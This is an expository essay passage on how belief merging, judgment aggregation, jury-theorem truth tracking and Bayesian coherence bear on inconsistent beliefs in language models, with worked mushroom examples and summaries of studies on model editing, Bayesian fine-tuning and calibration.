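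Suppose three sources describe the mushroom. A field guide identifies it as a death cap, which is unsafe to eat. A forum post identifies it as a different species that is safe. A third writer agrees that it is a death cap but believes cooking makes death caps safe.

| Source | It is a death cap | Death caps are not safe to eat | It is safe to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field guide | yes | yes | no |
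| Forum post | no | yes | yes |
| Third writer | yes | no | yes |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

Each source is consistent, but the majority view is not. It consists of exactly the three beliefs that the mushroom model started with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern study of this problem to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who found it in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant did it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. A majority can answer "yes" to each question while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. It can arise only among three or more statements that conflict when taken together, because consistent voters can't give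 a majority to both a statement and its negation.

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) tested whether language models acquire inconsistencies this way. They invented a language in which every sentence compares two of 200 items. The items can be read as tennis players, for example, and a sentence as "player 2 is taller than player 3". Three sentences conflict if they put A above B, B above C and C above A.

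Each simulated author had a consistent ranking of some of the items and wrote short texts that stated parts of it and drew conclusions from them. Groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors produced 120 collections of about 100,000 texts each. Betz and Richardson trained a model from scratch on each collection. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" and recorded the probability the model gave to each. They compared this confidence with the share of authors who held the belief, counting an author who expressed no view as half a vote.

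A model's confidence was close to the vote share when nearly all the authors expressed a view, but could be quite far from it when many did not. Some models violated up to one in five of the sampled constraints on triples of sentences. Models tended to violate more constraints when the authors' vote shares also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models were inconsistent because they had aggregated the authors' judgments one sentence at a time. This probably explains part of the inconsistency, but a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

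The figures also depend on a strict measure. When three sentences can't all be true, Betz and Richardson require the two lowest confidences to add up to no more than 1. Confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore count as a violation, since 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Yet they are possible as probabilities, because at most two of the sentences can be true and the three confidences add up to 2. If every author ranks every item and can express the whole ranking, the vote shares are always consistent as probabilities. The contradiction appears only when someone turns the shares into a list of accepted sentences, as with the mushroom, where each statement has a share of two-thirds. The authors also disagreed far more than real ones do. The median correlation between their rankings was about 0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

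To reduce the inconsistency, Betz and Richardson trained each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, they gave the model 200 sentences it believed strongly and had it write several continuations of each. A program kept sentences from the most probable continuations, hid the comparison word in each, and trained the model to fill it in. The procedure never checked the sentences for consistency, yet the share of violations fell from roughly 15 percent to less than 4 percent in models trained on texts from groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and expressed only some of their beliefs. Further training on the authors' own texts did not bring a comparable improvement.

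This probably happened because the models had learned to draw conclusions as well as to repeat claims. When a model reasoned from its beliefs, it sometimes wrote a conclusion that it disbelieved when asked directly, and training on that conclusion changed the belief. The models still had opinions after they became more consistent. Their confidences typically moved towards 0.5 at first, but then grew more extreme again and eventually changed very little. The experiment couldn't test whether the new beliefs were more accurate, because there was no correct ranking to compare them with.

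Betz and Richardson leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text contradict themselves for the same reason. Later tests suggest that it is at most part of the explanation. In Betz and Richardson's count, the vote shares for a statement and its negation always add up to one, but the probabilities that Li and colleagues measured often did not. Macaw also believed that a poodle is a bathroom, which can't be a majority view. Deductive Closure Training applies a similar remedy to ordinary language, but it did better than training on the seeds alone only with its consistency step, so unchecked self-training may work less well outside an artificial language.

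### Merging under constraints

Belief merging uses the sources' separate belief bases instead of the majority's verdict on each statement. A profile $E$ lists these belief bases, including duplicates when sources hold the same beliefs. A merging operator $\Delta$ combines them into one belief base, written $\Delta_\mu(E)$, which must satisfy an integrity constraint $\mu$, such as "death caps are not safe to eat".

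*An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) explains the standard postulates, which Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed.

| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraint. |
| IC1 | The result is consistent if the constraint is. |
| IC2 | If the sources and the constraint do not conflict, the result is all of them taken together. |
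| IC3 | The wording of the sources and the constraint makes no difference. |
| IC4 | If two sources each satisfy the constraint, the result of merging them is consistent with both or with neither. |
| IC5 and IC6 | If the results for two groups are compatible, merging the groups gives those two results taken together. |
| IC7 and IC8 | If a stricter constraint still allows some of the chosen worlds, the operator chooses exactly those. |

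IC2 means that merging can produce beliefs that no source held. If one source states only that the mushroom is a death cap and another states only that death caps are not safe, the merged base implies that the mushroom is not safe. IC4 prevents the operator from favoring one of two sources. IC7 and IC8 extend the last two AGM postulates for revision. Merging a single source under a constraint amounts to revising it by that constraint. As with revision, every operator that satisfies the postulates corresponds to a way of ranking worlds by plausibility. The ranking depends on the whole profile, and the operator chooses the most plausible worlds that satisfy the constraint.

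The most common operators rank worlds by their distance from the sources:

$$D(w, E) = f\bigl(d(w, K_1), \ldots, d(w, K_n)\bigr)$$

Here $d(w, K_i)$ is the distance from world $w$ to the nearest world that source $i$ considers possible, and $f$ combines the distances into an overall score. Two choices of $d$ are standard. The drastic distance is 0 if two worlds are the same and 1 otherwise, so $d(w, K_i)$ depends only on whether source $i$ considers $w$ possible. The Hamming distance, which Dalal's revision rule also uses, is the number of basic statements on which two worlds differ.

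The simplest choice of $f$ is the sum. Another, Gmax, ranks worlds by their largest distance, with the smallest ranked first, and breaks ties by the second-largest distance, then the third, and so on. Gmin compares the distances from smallest to largest instead. With either distance measure, all three satisfy IC0 to IC8.

The table shows the Hamming distances for the three sources on the mushroom.

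| World | Field guide | Forum post | Third writer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: death cap, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2: death cap, not safe | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3: not a death cap, safe | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4: not a death cap, not safe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

World 1 has the smallest total, but the constraint that death caps are not safe excludes it. Worlds 2 and 3 tie, so the merged belief is that the mushroom is either a death cap or safe, but not both. The drastic distance and Gmax give the same tie. The tie seems like a fair summary of the evidence, since each world has one source supporting it and the third writer's view is equally far from both. A second field guide that agreed with the first would break the tie in favor of "death cap".

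The sum and Gmax can give different results. Suppose one financial expert predicts that four shares will all rise, and another predicts that they will all fall. With the Hamming distance, all sixteen possible worlds have a sum of 4, so the sum doesn't favour any of them. Gmax selects the six worlds in which exactly two shares rise, because each is at distance 2 from both experts. The sum is a majority operator, so an opinion will prevail if enough sources repeat it. Gmax is an arbitration operator, which spreads the disagreement as evenly as possible across the sources. Choosing between the two can be partly a moral question.

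### Representing the sources or finding the truth

Splitting the difference between the two financial experts may be a good compromise, but it is an odd forecast because neither expert considered any of the six chosen worlds possible. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) therefore distinguishes two aims. Merging should produce the base that best represents the sources on the synthesis view, and get as close as possible to the true state of the world on the epistemic view. The IC postulates apply equally well to merging people's goals, where there is no true answer, so they can't be enough for the epistemic view.

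Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument that a group can find the truth. If jurors vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same probability, above one-half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. Christian List and Robert Goodin later extended this to more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to choose the true option than any particular false one.

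Everaere and colleagues extended the theorem to sources that leave several worlds open. Let $p$ be the probability that a source leaves the true world $w^*$ open, and let $q_i$ be the probability that it leaves the false world $w_i$ open. A source is reliable in the sense of the theorem if $p > q_i$ for every false world. A high $p$ isn't enough, because a source that leaves every world open has $p = 1$ but also has $q_i = 1$ for every false world.

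Now let $s(w)$ be the number of sources that consider $w$ possible. If $n$ sources are independent, reliable and have the same probabilities $p$ and $q_i$, then for every false world

$$P\bigl(s(w^*) > s(w_i)\bigr) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The proof uses the law of large numbers. As $n$ grows, the share of sources that include the true world gets close to $p$, and the share that include $w_i$ gets close to $q_i$. Once each share differs from its expected value by less than half the gap between $p$ and $q_i$, more sources include the true world than include $w_i$. The probability $p$ can be well below one-half, as long as it is greater than every $q_i$.

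Everaere and colleagues turned this result into a truth-tracking postulate. It requires that, as the number of such sources grows, the probability that the operator returns the true world and no other approaches 1. They report that some IC operators satisfy it and others do not:

| Operator | Satisfies the truth-tracking postulate |
|---|---|
| Drastic distance with sum or Gmax | yes |
| Any distance with Gmin | yes |
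| Hamming distance with sum | no |
| Hamming distance with Gmax | no |

The operators that succeed all amount to approval voting, in which each voter can support any number of options. With the drastic distance, the sum counts the sources that exclude a world, so the world that the most sources allow has the smallest sum. Gmin compares the smallest distances first, so it favors the world at distance zero from the most sources.

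To estimate how many sources are needed, Everaere and colleagues simulated the drastic distance with sum, using 1,000 random profiles for each setting. They gave every false world the same probability $q$. With 128 possible worlds and $p = 0.9$, the operator found the true world more than 90 percent of the time with 40 sources if $q$ was 0.6, 230 if it was 0.8 and 800 if it was 0.85. With 1,024 worlds, $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$, fewer than 50 sources were enough. The gap between $p$ and $q$ mattered more than how high they were. These results are encouraging, but the simulations made all errors equally likely, whereas training text contains widespread misconceptions, and its writers are not independent because they copy one another.

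### When the choice of distance decides the answer

The Hamming distance can fail even under the conditions of the theorem, as in this constructed example. Suppose 100 guidebooks report whether a wood contains death caps, field mushrooms and chanterelles. Write 1 for present and 0 for absent, so 110 means death caps and field mushrooms but no chanterelles. None of the three grows there, so the true world is 000. Each guidebook independently has a 28 percent chance of reporting 000, and an 18 percent chance of reporting each of 110, 101, 011 and 111. The true world is the most likely report, so the guidebooks are reliable in the required sense. The table gives the expected total distances.

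| World | Guidebooks reporting it | Total drastic distance | Total Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 28 | **72** | 162 |
| 111 | 18 | 82 | **138** |
| 110, 101 or 011 (each) | 18 | 82 | 146 |
| 100, 010 or 001 (each) | 0 | 100 | 154 |

The drastic distance with sum returns 000, which is right. The Hamming distance with sum returns 111, which is wrong about every species. Each species appears in three of the four false reports, so 54 percent of the guidebooks list it, even though the false reports disagree about the details. Adding more guidebooks makes this mistake more certain. Gmax with the Hamming distance returns a tie between 110, 101 and 011, because these are the only worlds that no guidebook contradicts on all three species.

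A language model that adopted the vote share for each sentence would make the same mistake as the Hamming distance with sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that taking the majority view on each statement minimises the total Hamming distance. The model would have a confidence of 0.54 in each species, and its three beliefs would be consistent but false, so a program looking for contradictions would find nothing to repair. No one could recover the right answer from these three confidences alone, because they would be the same if 54 percent of guidebooks had reported 111 and the other 46 percent had reported 000. Even the drastic distance would return 111 in that case. The drastic distance depends on how many sources held each complete view, and someone would have to ask the model about combinations of species to learn anything about that.

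The drastic distance also has a weakness: it rates a source with one mistake in a hundred statements no better than a source with a hundred mistakes. Which distance works better depends on how sources go wrong. In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2020) study sources that swap the true world for another and sources that get individual basic statements wrong. For each kind of error, they identify distance-based operators that return the world most likely to have produced the reports.

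The connection with the Hamming distance is easy to see when every source reports a single world. Suppose there are $m$ basic statements, and a source gets each one wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one-half. The probability of a report that differs from the true world on $k$ statements is

$$\varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$$

Each additional difference makes a report less likely by the same factor, so the world with the smallest total Hamming distance from the reports makes the full set of reports most likely. The guidebooks' mistakes don't follow this pattern. If they did, reports with one mistake, such as 100, would be more common than reports with two, but the example has no reports with exactly one mistake.

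Pigozzi and Hartmann's simulations in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking* are more favorable to the Hamming distance with sum. The simulated groups judged two premises and a conclusion, as in the court case. Each member had the same probability, called their competence, of judging each premise correctly, and errors on the two premises were independent. Pigozzi and Hartmann compared merging with two simpler procedures. The premise-based procedure takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, while the conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on the conclusion.

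In groups of three, merging was the most likely to get every premise and the conclusion right. In larger groups, merging was the best way to reach the right conclusion when competence was between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the premise-based procedure was slightly better when competence was high.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Pigozzi and Hartmann counted a tie that included the right answer as a success, and small groups often produce ties. The success at middling competence is also misleading. In simulations where each premise had a 20 percent chance of being true, merging was right about the conclusion almost every time even when competence was 0.5, which means the members were guessing. But the conclusion is false 96 percent of the time in those simulations, so a procedure that always answered "no" would do just as well.

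Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, calculated how strong this tendency to answer "no" is. Suppose both premises, and therefore the conclusion, are true. In a large group with competence $p$, a share $p$ of the members accept each premise and a share $p^2$ accept the conclusion. Rejecting one premise means rejecting the conclusion as well, so merging compares the votes on both together. It accepts the conclusion only if

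$$p + p^2 > 1$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.618. The premise-based procedure needs only $p > 0.5$, and the conclusion-based procedure needs $p^2 > 0.5$, or $p$ above about 0.707. A large group with a competence of 0.6 would therefore reject a true conclusion under merging, but accept it under the premise-based procedure.

Merging counts a disagreement about a premise twice, once directly and once through the conclusion. The premise-based procedure avoids this by minimising the Hamming distance over the premises alone. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) show that, given some reasonable requirements, a premise-based procedure tracks the truth better than any other. So the Hamming distance seems a good choice when sources make independent errors on separate facts and the operator counts only those facts. Applying it to all of a language model's statements would count many of them twice,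 since the statements include consequences and paraphrases of one another.

### Merging sources that know different things

The jury theorem assumes that all sources are equally reliable, but real sources tend to know about different things. Singleton and Booth (2024), in *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources*, give the example of a patient who may have either or both of two conditions. A doctor can tell whether the patient has at least one of them, but not which. A technician can test only for the first. If the patient has only the second condition, the doctor finds that the patient has at least one and the technician rules out the first, so together they identify the second. If the patient has both, the technician confirms the first, but neither source can tell whether the patient also has the second.

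Singleton and Booth show that sources with a broad enough range of expertise between them can reveal the true state, even if no single source is an expert on everything. Their result requires each source to report everything it considers possible, including statements that contradict each other. Authors rarely write that way, so a model's training text is unlikely to show the limits of each author's knowledge.

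Sources may also learn over time. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026) applies the theory of learning by revision to groups. All the agents start with the same plausibility order and use the same revision rule, but each receives a different stream of observations. Every observation is true, and the group eventually receives all the true ones. After each step, an operator merges the agents' plausibility orders into one for the group.

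If the agents revise by conditioning, the operator can keep the worlds that no agent has deleted. Gierasimczuk and Skafte proved that the group then learns exactly what a single conditioning agent would learn from the combined observations. This is because conditioning gives the same result whatever the order of the observations, so it doesn't matter how the observations are divided among the agents.

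Lexicographic revision is harder to merge because it never deletes any worlds. Suppose two foragers explore a wood that contains both death caps and field mushrooms. Both start out thinking it more plausible that only death caps grow there. The first finds both species and changes her mind, while the second finds only death caps and has no reason to change hers. If the merging operator keeps only the preferences they share, the group has no opinion about which world is more plausible. If a third forager also finds only death caps and the operator follows the majority, the first forager is outvoted and the group believes forever that no field mushrooms grow there, even though her evidence was enough to settle the question.

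Counting sources works in the jury theorem because each source has an equal and independent chance of being right. But here the first forager has seen everything the others have and more, so her opinion should prevail however many disagree. Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose a descendant merge, which keeps a record of the original order and gives priority to changes from it. In the example, only the first forager has changed her order, so the group adopts her view. Gierasimczuk and Skafte conjecture, but have not proved, that descendant merge lets a group of lexicographic revisers learn from true observations if the group starts from a suitable order.

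Descendant merge can fail when some observations are false. Suppose only death caps grow in the wood, but the first forager mistakes one for a field mushroom. The second forager later establishes that there are no field mushrooms. The first forager has changed her order and the second has not, so descendant merge adopts the mistake and ignores the correction. Giving the second forager priority fixes this, but only because she is the one who is right. To use a priority rule on training text, one would need to know which reports correct which.

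## Adjusting degrees of belief instead of accepting and rejecting statements

Most of the repairs described so far accept some statements and reject others. Bayesians instead treat belief as a matter of degree and require only that the degrees be probabilistically coherent, meaning that some assignment of probabilities to possible worlds yields all of them. A contradiction is then a set of degrees of belief that no such assignment can yield. One can repair it by changing the degrees, without having to reject any statement.

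The usual argument for coherence is that an agent with coherent probabilities never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose the mushroom model treats each confidence as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. It would pay 0.80 for "death cap" and 0.85 for "safe to eat", or 1.65 in total. If death caps are not safe, at most one ticket can pay out, so the model loses at least 0.65 whatever the mushroom is. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) cite such "Dutch book" arguments as the standard case for Bayesianism, which they treat as the gold standard for belief revision.

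### Normalising the mushroom

We can make the mushroom model coherent by holding the rule fixed, so that the probability of a mushroom being both a death cap and safe is zero. We then treat the two confidences as independent, multiply them in each remaining world, and divide each product by the sum of the products.

| World | Product | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Death cap, not safe | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.375 |
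| Not a death cap, safe | 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Neither a death cap nor safe | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 | 0.09 |

Deductive Closure Training computes the same products, but it picks the largest and trains the model on "safe to eat" as true. Normalising instead lowers the confidence in both statements. A forager who hears only that the mushroom is safe may eat it, but will throw it away on hearing that it has a 53 percent chance of being safe.

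The lost probabilities also matter when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone finds a sac at the base of the stem, which is three times as likely if the mushroom is a death cap as if it is anything else. Multiplying 0.375 by three and normalising again raises "death cap" to 0.64 and lowers "safe" to 0.30. If the model had been certain the mushroom was safe, "death cap" would have started at zero, and multiplying it by three would have left it there.

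The figures depend heavily on the independence assumption. Before we impose the rule, the model's two confidences only limit the probability that both statements are true to between 0.65 and 0.80. Assuming independence gives 0.68. At 0.65, the normalised probabilities would be 0.57 for "safe", 0.43 for "death cap" and zero for "neither". At 0.80, they would be 0.25, zero and 0.75, so the mushroom would most likely be some other poisonous species. All these results are coherent, and choosing between them requires asking the model about combinations of statements.

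Normalising doesn't stop Deductive Closure Training from double-counting paraphrases either. Adding the death cap's Latin name as a separate statement, also with confidence 0.80, raises the probability of "death cap" from 0.375 to 0.71.

### Turning probabilities back into beliefs

People often want a plain answer, so a Bayesian still needs an acceptance rule, which determines what to believe outright given the probabilities. The obvious rule, to accept every statement whose probability reaches some threshold, along with its consequences, can lead to contradictions. For example, the mushroom model's three contradictory beliefs can each have a probability of two-thirds, so a Bayesian with a threshold of two-thirds would accept them all. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because in a fair lottery with three tickets, someone using the same threshold would believe that each ticket will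 lose, even though one must win.

A higher threshold avoids this particular contradiction, but Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, found that the rule can still respond badly to new evidence. Suppose ticket 1 has a probability of one-half of winning, tickets 2 and 3 have one-quarter each, and the threshold is three-quarters. The rule accepts that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, so it also accepts that ticket 1 will win. Now someone withdraws ticket 3. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to two-thirds, while the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls to two-thirds. Both are below the threshold, so the rule no longer accepts that ticket 1 will win, even though the evidence favours it. Setting different thresholds for different statements can avoid this, but then the agent may fail to believe a statement that it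 would believe however an open question were answered. Lin and Kelly report that no combination of thresholds below 1 avoids both problems when there are at least three tickets.

They therefore ask for more than consistency. Bayesian conditioning on evidence $E$ removes the worlds where $E$ is false and scales up the rest, much as conditioning on a plausibility order deletes worlds. An acceptance rule tracks conditioning if two routes always lead to the same beliefs. The agent can accept beliefs first and then revise them by $E$, or it can condition its probabilities on $E$ first and then accept beliefs:

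$$B_p(E) = B_{p|E}(\top)$$

Here $B_p(E)$ is what an agent with probabilities $p$ believes after revising by $E$, $p|E$ is the result of conditioning $p$ on $E$, and $\top$ stands for no new information. An agent that tracks conditioning could forget its probabilities, reason with plain beliefs, and still reach the same beliefs as a Bayesian.

Lin and Kelly call an acceptance rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

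- It never accepts a contradiction.
- It accepts each complete answer to the question over some range of probabilities.
- Over some other range, it leaves at least two answers open.
- If it accepts an answer, it still does so when that answer becomes more probable and the others shrink in proportion.

They proved that when a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies the AGM postulates. Two of the postulates, inclusion and vacuity, are enough to cause the conflict. Inclusion forbids adding anything that does not follow from the old beliefs and the evidence, and vacuity forbids giving anything up when the evidence is compatible with the old beliefs. A rule that tracked conditioning and satisfied both would have to choose a single answer for almost every set of probabilities or fail one of the other conditions.

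Lin and Kelly blame vacuity. In their example, you know that at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys, so you come to believe that one of them owns a Ford, mostly because you think Nogot does. Then you learn that Nogot was only pretending to own one. This news is compatible with your belief that one of them owns a Ford, so vacuity requires you to keep that belief and conclude that Havit is the owner. But you have lost your main reason for the belief, and it seems better to have no opinion.

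### Two ways to keep beliefs and probabilities in step

Lin and Kelly's own rule, which combines earlier proposals by Isaac Levi and Yoav Shoham, ranks one answer above another only if the first is more than $t$ times as probable. The agent accepts that the truth is among the answers with nothing ranked above them. Conditioning never changes the odds between the answers that remain, so the ranking stays correct and the agent can revise what it accepts using the ranking alone.

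In the normalised mushroom example with $t = 5$, "safe" is 5.7 times as probable as "neither", so the model rejects "neither". "Safe" is only 1.4 times as probable as "death cap", so the model keeps both and believes that the mushroom is one or the other. If the model then learns that the mushroom is not safe, it should conclude under the vacuity postulate that the mushroom is a death cap. But "death cap" is only four times as probable as "neither", so under the odds rule the model leaves both open. The odds rule ranks "safe" above "neither" but does not rank "death cap" against either of them. An AGM plausibility order does not allow this pattern.

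Hannes Leitgeb proposed a different rule, based on stability. A statement is stable if its probability would stay above a threshold of at least one-half after the agent learned anything compatible with it. The agent believes the strongest stable statement and everything that follows from it. With a threshold of one-half, the mushroom model believes "safe", because its probability, 0.53, is greater than that of all the alternatives combined. With a threshold of 0.6, it believes only "safe or a death cap".

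The stable statements form nested sets that yield an AGM revision rule, but by Lin and Kelly's theorem that rule can't track conditioning. Mierzewski's *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) therefore keeps the stability rule and gives up AGM. The agent conditions its probabilities and then reapplies the stability rule, so its revisions track conditioning by definition. The paper describes these revisions exactly without mentioning probabilities, but the description is much more intricate than a ranking of worlds.

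These revisions satisfy vacuity, which requires giving nothing up, but they can add too much. Suppose a mushroom is equally likely to come from an oak wood or a pine wood, and has a 60 percent chance of being safe in either case. With a threshold of one-half, "safe" is not stable, because if the forager learned only that the mushroom was not both safe and from the pine wood, the probability that it is safe would fall to 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 percent. But if she learns which wood it came from, "safe" becomes stable at 60 percent. So she would come to believe the mushroom is safe on hearing about either wood, even though the wood makes no difference to its safety. The odds rule never does this, which is a good reason to prefer it.

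Leitgeb's preferred reply is to let the agent believe any stable statement, not necessarily the strongest. AGM revision then always leads to stable beliefs, but the probability needed for belief may have to change during a revision. Mierzewski sees no clear reason to accept such a change unless one already wants the AGM postulates. The simpler lesson for training a model is that a list of statements maintained by AGM revision will sometimes disagree with confidences updated by conditioning, even if the two agree at first.

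### Testing an edited model against an exact Bayesian agent

To compare a real network with the Bayesian standard, we need to know what an ideal agent would believe given the same training text. Hase and colleagues created a corpus for which they could calculate this. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts. Some properties depended on others; for example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. The corpus was deliberately noisy and included sentences with "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false". They then trained a small language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus from scratch.

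The Bayesian agent learned from the same corpus by counting. It started with one imaginary observation of every possible value, then added the real ones. To predict an occupation, it averaged over the places where the person might have studied:

$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\, p(\text{school})$$

Hase and colleagues then changed one fact in each of 5,000 test cases. The agent treated the new fact as 1,000 extra observations, or as many as it needed to give the fact a probability of at least 0.95. They gave the language model a small round of fine-tuning on the new sentence. The table covers edits that should also have changed the answer to a related question, such as one about the person's occupation.

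| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian agent on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement on the related fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the probability of the related fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Agreement on the same property of other entities | 91% | 90% |

The model learned the new sentence but almost nothing that followed from it. In one case, it accepted that a woman had studied at a university in San Salvador but, unlike the Bayesian agent, did not change her occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. It also did not accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end.

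The model had memorised sentences containing "not" and "and" without learning what the words meant, so it was already failing at logic before any edit. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also trained only on the new sentence, whereas Deductive Closure Training adds its implications. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on a new sentence alone won't update related beliefs, but it does not rule out also training the model on the right probabilities for those beliefs.

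Working out those probabilities is one of the 12 open problems Hase and colleagues describe. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or something else. If it learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, even experts may disagree about how much this raises the probability that the animal is venomous. Edits also usually come without a source that would indicate how far to trust them. And a model trained on text by many authors may imitate different people in different contexts, which makes it unclear whose beliefs an edit should change.

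### Teaching a model to update

Fine-tuning can teach a model to update more like a Bayesian when the evidence is in its prompt. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. There were only 624 possible sets of preferences, so a program could calculate the exact probability of each one after every round.

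Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of the exact Bayesian program. Training on the program's recommendations worked better, even though they were often wrong in early rounds. After five rounds, the original 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model chose correctly 37 percent of the time, the copy trained on true choices 61 percent, and the copy trained on the program's recommendations 76 percent. The program itself reached 81 percent. The true choices include information that nobody could have inferred from the earlier rounds, so a model can't learn from them how strongly the evidence supports a guess.

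A model could imitate these guesses without having anything like the program's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same Gemma models were doing this. They set four increasingly strict requirements: the model should act like the Bayesian program, represent its beliefs internally, use those beliefs when choosing, and turn them into choices correctly.

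| Test | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian program | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correct response to an implanted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when exact arithmetic replaces the model's own choice | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the second requirement, they trained linear classifiers to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the network's internal activity. These beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, and they were closer to the program's beliefs in the model trained on Bayesian guesses.

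They then replaced part of that activity with a pattern representing a particular preference, such as for cheap flights. The score gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that ignored the inserted pattern would score 0.50. The model trained on true choices scored barely above 0.50. When it received beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model instead, its score rose to 0.61, still well below the Bayesian-trained model's 0.77. So the Bayesian-trained model seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better.

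In the third test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used classifiers to read out each model's beliefs, then calculated exactly which flight was best given those beliefs. This barely helped the Bayesian-trained model, so its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs, at least as far as the classifiers can read them. The other model improved by 0.09, so it had information it was not using.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model a usable form of Bayesian updating, but the task was unusually simple. The program treated the user's preferences about price, duration and other features as independent, and an exact answer always existed. The models also learned about each new user from the prompt, whereas Hase and colleagues changed facts stored in the weights. These results don't show that a model trained on Bayesian guesses would adjust its stored beliefs coherently after an edit.

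### Cost, priors and the meaning of the numbers

A general model cannot do exact Bayesian updating because there are far too many possible worlds to consider. Hase and colleagues add that even an agent that could keep its beliefs coherent should not devote all its effort to this when it has other goals. Training on small problems with exact answers may avoid some of this work. Qiu and colleagues found that models trained on the flight task also improved at recommending hotels and shopping for real products, where a full Bayesian calculation would be hard to specify.

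A second objection is that Bayesian updating needs a prior, the probabilities an agent has before the evidence arrives, and a prior can be coherent and still be very bad. Two rational agents with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so Hase and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a model's response to an edit without knowing its background beliefs. This is also a practical problem, since Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models shown a series of coin flips broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, but made errors mainly because their priors were poor. The choice of prior for the teacher made little difference in the flight task, but that task provided five rounds of direct evidence about a user, which is more than a model has for many of its beliefs.

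The most serious objection is that a model's token probabilities may not be degrees of belief. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, consider a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that predicts text should say "heads" as often as writers do. A model that wants to be right as often as possible should always say "heads", even if the coin is only slightly biased. Neither model's token probability for "heads" is the probability that the coin lands heads. By the same reasoning, a model trained to give the best answer should say "yes, it is safe" almost every time when the probability of safety is 0.53. Normalising its token probabilities would adjust numbers that aren't its degrees of belief.

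Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer, since an agent that aims at accuracy has no reason to exaggerate that number. They concede that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated, so claims given 70 percent, for example, may be true much more or less often than that. Stated confidence can also diverge widely from the token probabilities of the model's answers. In one experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities explained only 4.9 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Findings differ on which measure is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

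Hofweber and colleagues defend using token probabilities to measure degrees of belief, but only for some models. They argue that a model trained purely to predict text may have no beliefs, because its internal states only need to predict text well, whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states, and coherence norms then apply.

The same kind of fine-tuning can also make the probabilities less reliable. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. By this measure, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered directly. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration, and so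 did step-by-step reasoning. The models with the most trustworthy probabilities are therefore the ones that may not have beliefs, on Hofweber and colleagues' account. Anyone who wants to normalise a fine-tuned model's confidences should first check them on questions with known answers.

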